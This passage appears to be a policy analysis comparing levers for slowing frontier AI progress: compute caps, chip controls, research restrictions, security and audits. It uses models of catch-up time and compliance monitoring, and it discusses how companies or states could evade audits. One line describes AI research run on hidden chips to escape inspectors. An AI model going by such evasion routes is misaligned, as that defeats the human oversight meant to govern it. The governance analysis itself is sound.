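A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a second, cruder estimate of the effect:

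software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Cutting research compute from 66 to 15 per cent of the total would multiply progress by (15 ÷ 66)^0.45, or about 0.51, if labour stayed the same. Labour would probably fall too, since the AI systems doing research run on the same chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But that model assumes that new ideas depend on compute for experiments, so it rules out the runaway software progress that a cap is partly meant to prevent.

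The plan's main weakness is the audit. On the proposal's website, its designers concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown that companies had strong reasons to evade. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with extra measures. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one capped at 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, or two-fifths more than allowed.

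Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, worry most about two loopholes. Without lying outright, a company could have capability research done on chips outside its own count, or it could classify the research as something else. They would address the classification problem by counting doubtful cases as capability research. They would also mostly ignore work that needs little compute, which is sensible for an auditor but leaves out the quarter of Barnett's innovations that needed almost none.

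Closing these loopholes requires evidence from people. AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, backed by harsh penalties, might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as employees. Even the best compute-only plan therefore includes a modest measure aimed at talent.

### The case for several levers

Compute rules cannot cover all of the research that makes them less effective. Scher notes that a cluster of eight H100s, enough for about half of Barnett's innovations, is more than ordinary consumers own, but no known method can reliably find one that small. He concludes that an agreement to halt AI progress needs both chip controls and research restrictions. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) describes three kinds of improvement that don't change the trained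 model. A developer can use more compute to run it, build better software around it, or connect it to restricted assets. A cap on research compute might slow the design of that software, but a threshold for training compute would not cover any of the three.

Other levers, in turn, depend on compute monitoring. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could evade almost any rule by breaking it on unmonitored chips. For example, a ban on using new models for research would have little effect if inspectors couldn't account for all the company's chips. This argument supports starting with compute, but not relying on it alone.

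No published study compares the results of a compute-only regime with those of a mixed one, and no government has run the two in a way that would allow it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. The nearest thing to a formal comparison is Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which gets harder as the gap closes. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

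T = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. Gan assumes a follower six months behind that would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, figures that come from AI Futures Project. These imply that about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying.

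A fuller version, in which research speeds up as models improve, gives these results:

| Change | What it represents | Catch-up time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | Chip restrictions | 1.3 months |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter | Chip restrictions | 1.5 months |
| Halve the rate of copying | Better security for algorithms | 2.9 months |

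Gan changes one factor at a time, but the simpler formula can also test a combination. Halving either the follower's research speed or its copying rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to a little over 16. Halving both raises it to 24, an increase of 12 months. The two separate increases add up to less than nine months because a follower slowed in only one channel relies more on the other.

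The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. In Gan's model, research compute has to fall by three-quarters to halve the speed of research. The model also leaves out what each measure costs.

### Levers that get in each other's way

Each added lever requires another agency or gives an existing one a new job. In the United States, the Commerce Department already handles chips, the Treasury handles investment, and the Justice Department handles bulk personal data. Each uses its own definitions, and a company can look for gaps between them.

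More checks also produce more false alarms if any one of them can trigger an inspection. Suppose four independent checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of innocent sites. Together they will flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. For every 1,000 innocent sites, inspectors would have to clear about 185, compared with 50 under a single check.

Some combinations strengthen each other and others do damage:

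| Combination | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chip controls with laboratory security | Helpful, because a rival short of chips has more reason to steal methods |
| Chip controls with visa refusals | Harmful, because researchers stay with the rival and companies move jobs abroad |
| Compute thresholds with secret methods | Harmful, because regulators need to know how efficient training has become |
| Investment bans with monitoring | Harmful, because the ban ends most of the reports that investors would file |
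| Limits on training runs with unrestricted research | Harmful, because unused methods pile up and someone can steal them |

A rule can also backfire because of what a rival does. Gan considers a leader that slows down to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling. This lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 per cent. But if the follower keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down most near the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. A rule that makes the leader's researchers use older models raises the combined risk to 87 per cent, while dividing the leader's compute so that 5 per cent goes to capability research and 25 per cent to safety lowers it to 41 per cent. These figures depend on the assumed risks, but they suggest that assessments of a domestic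 rule should account for other countries.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, take a more favourable view of delaying the use of new models for research. They rate compute caps as about equal or slightly better, and would ideally use both, since a cap slows research immediately while a delay has more effect later. Their disagreement with Gan is partly about the rival. The case for the delay is much stronger if the other country has agreed to one too.

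### Three purposes

**Denying AI to a rival state.** Combining chip controls with laboratory security and identity checks on customers passes the test for this goal. A rival can get round chip controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, copying methods, distilling models or stealing weights. Better customs enforcement and licences for remote access would deal with smuggling and rental, but these are still controls on compute. Laboratory security blocks the theft of methods and weights, and identity checks make distillation harder. Chip controls mostly fail because of front companies and lax enforcement, while security fails because of insiders and hackers, so one event is unlikely to defeat both. Requiring Level 3 of RAND's security scheme would also affect only a few companies.

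The chip controls are still worth protecting. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and expects this advantage to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Visa refusals and limits on private investment fail the test because each closes only a minor route.

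Developers can avoid a compute threshold by training a small biological model, and lowering the threshold does not solve this. About 100 H100s, too few to detect from outside, could perform 10²³ FLOP in 39 days. Governance of these models should therefore rely mainly on controlling data, by requiring secure access to the most dangerous measurements of how viruses behave.

A developer could get around data controls by stealing the data, producing them in another country, or obtaining a model that someone else had trained on them. Restricting the weights of such models closes the last route. But data and weights are both files, and one theft could take both if they were held in the same secure environment. Weight restrictions would add more protection if the data and weights were kept in separate systems with different staff. Compute records from the secure environment would help show who had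 trained which model, but they would not help with models trained elsewhere.

**Enforcing a pause** is the purpose with the strongest case for several levers, and the highest costs. Developers can get around a compute cap with hidden clusters, better algorithms or the weights of existing models. The cap also becomes less effective over time because chips keep accumulating. In Gan's model, a follower that broke a joint pause at the start would take 12 months to catch the leader, but one that broke it two years later would take only 5.7, although the visible gap had not changed. Monitoring therefore has to become faster and more expensive. In the model's main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while compute that doubles every three months instead of six shortens it to 10.9.

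*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also argues that the longer a pause lasts, the cheaper and more tempting it becomes to exceed the limit. It recommends a cap on all research compute, a tax on use below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs as a backstop. The final training run accounts for only about 10 per cent of research compute, so capping runs alone would leave most research untouched.

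Research restrictions close the route through better algorithms, but they intrude on people far more. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify them, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, inspectors stationed permanently inside companies, and official review of papers before publication. His admittedly speculative guess is that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If that is even roughly right, the restrictions could extend the monitoring margin by years.

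Automating AI research could make both levers fail at once. An AI system doing research on hidden chips escapes the inspectors who count chips, and it has no colleagues who might report it. A pause therefore also needs to stop the spread of weights for models that can do research. Detection also needs to be fast. Forethought warns that if it takes days, a government breaking an agreement could copy its weights and new methods elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres.

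### Signs that a regime is failing

Regulators need agreed measurements for detecting when a regime has stopped working. The simplest is the number of leading models that fall below the threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did in California.

Another sign is a model that improves more than its declared compute and known methods can explain. Its developer may have made an honest discovery, but it may also have hidden chips or stolen a method. Testers can look for such jumps if they have access to unreleased models. In audited disclosures, the warning signs would be a growing share of compute that the auditor can't classify, or a large rise in work labelled as safety research while capabilities advance as fast as before.

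Changes in how officials defend a rule can be as revealing as the numbers. Gupta and Reddie use the term "objective drift" for a policy that begins as a response to a security threat and becomes a negotiation over industrial advantage. When officials relax a limit, they should be able to name the danger it addressed and explain why that danger has fallen. If they cite only exports and diplomacy, the limit has probably become a bargaining chip.

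For an agreement between rivals, the most important question is whether a violation can be detected and answered before the violator catches up. Under Gan's assumptions, detecting a violation after ten months is soon enough at the start of a pause. A year later, a violator needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who still take ten months would detect the violation too late.
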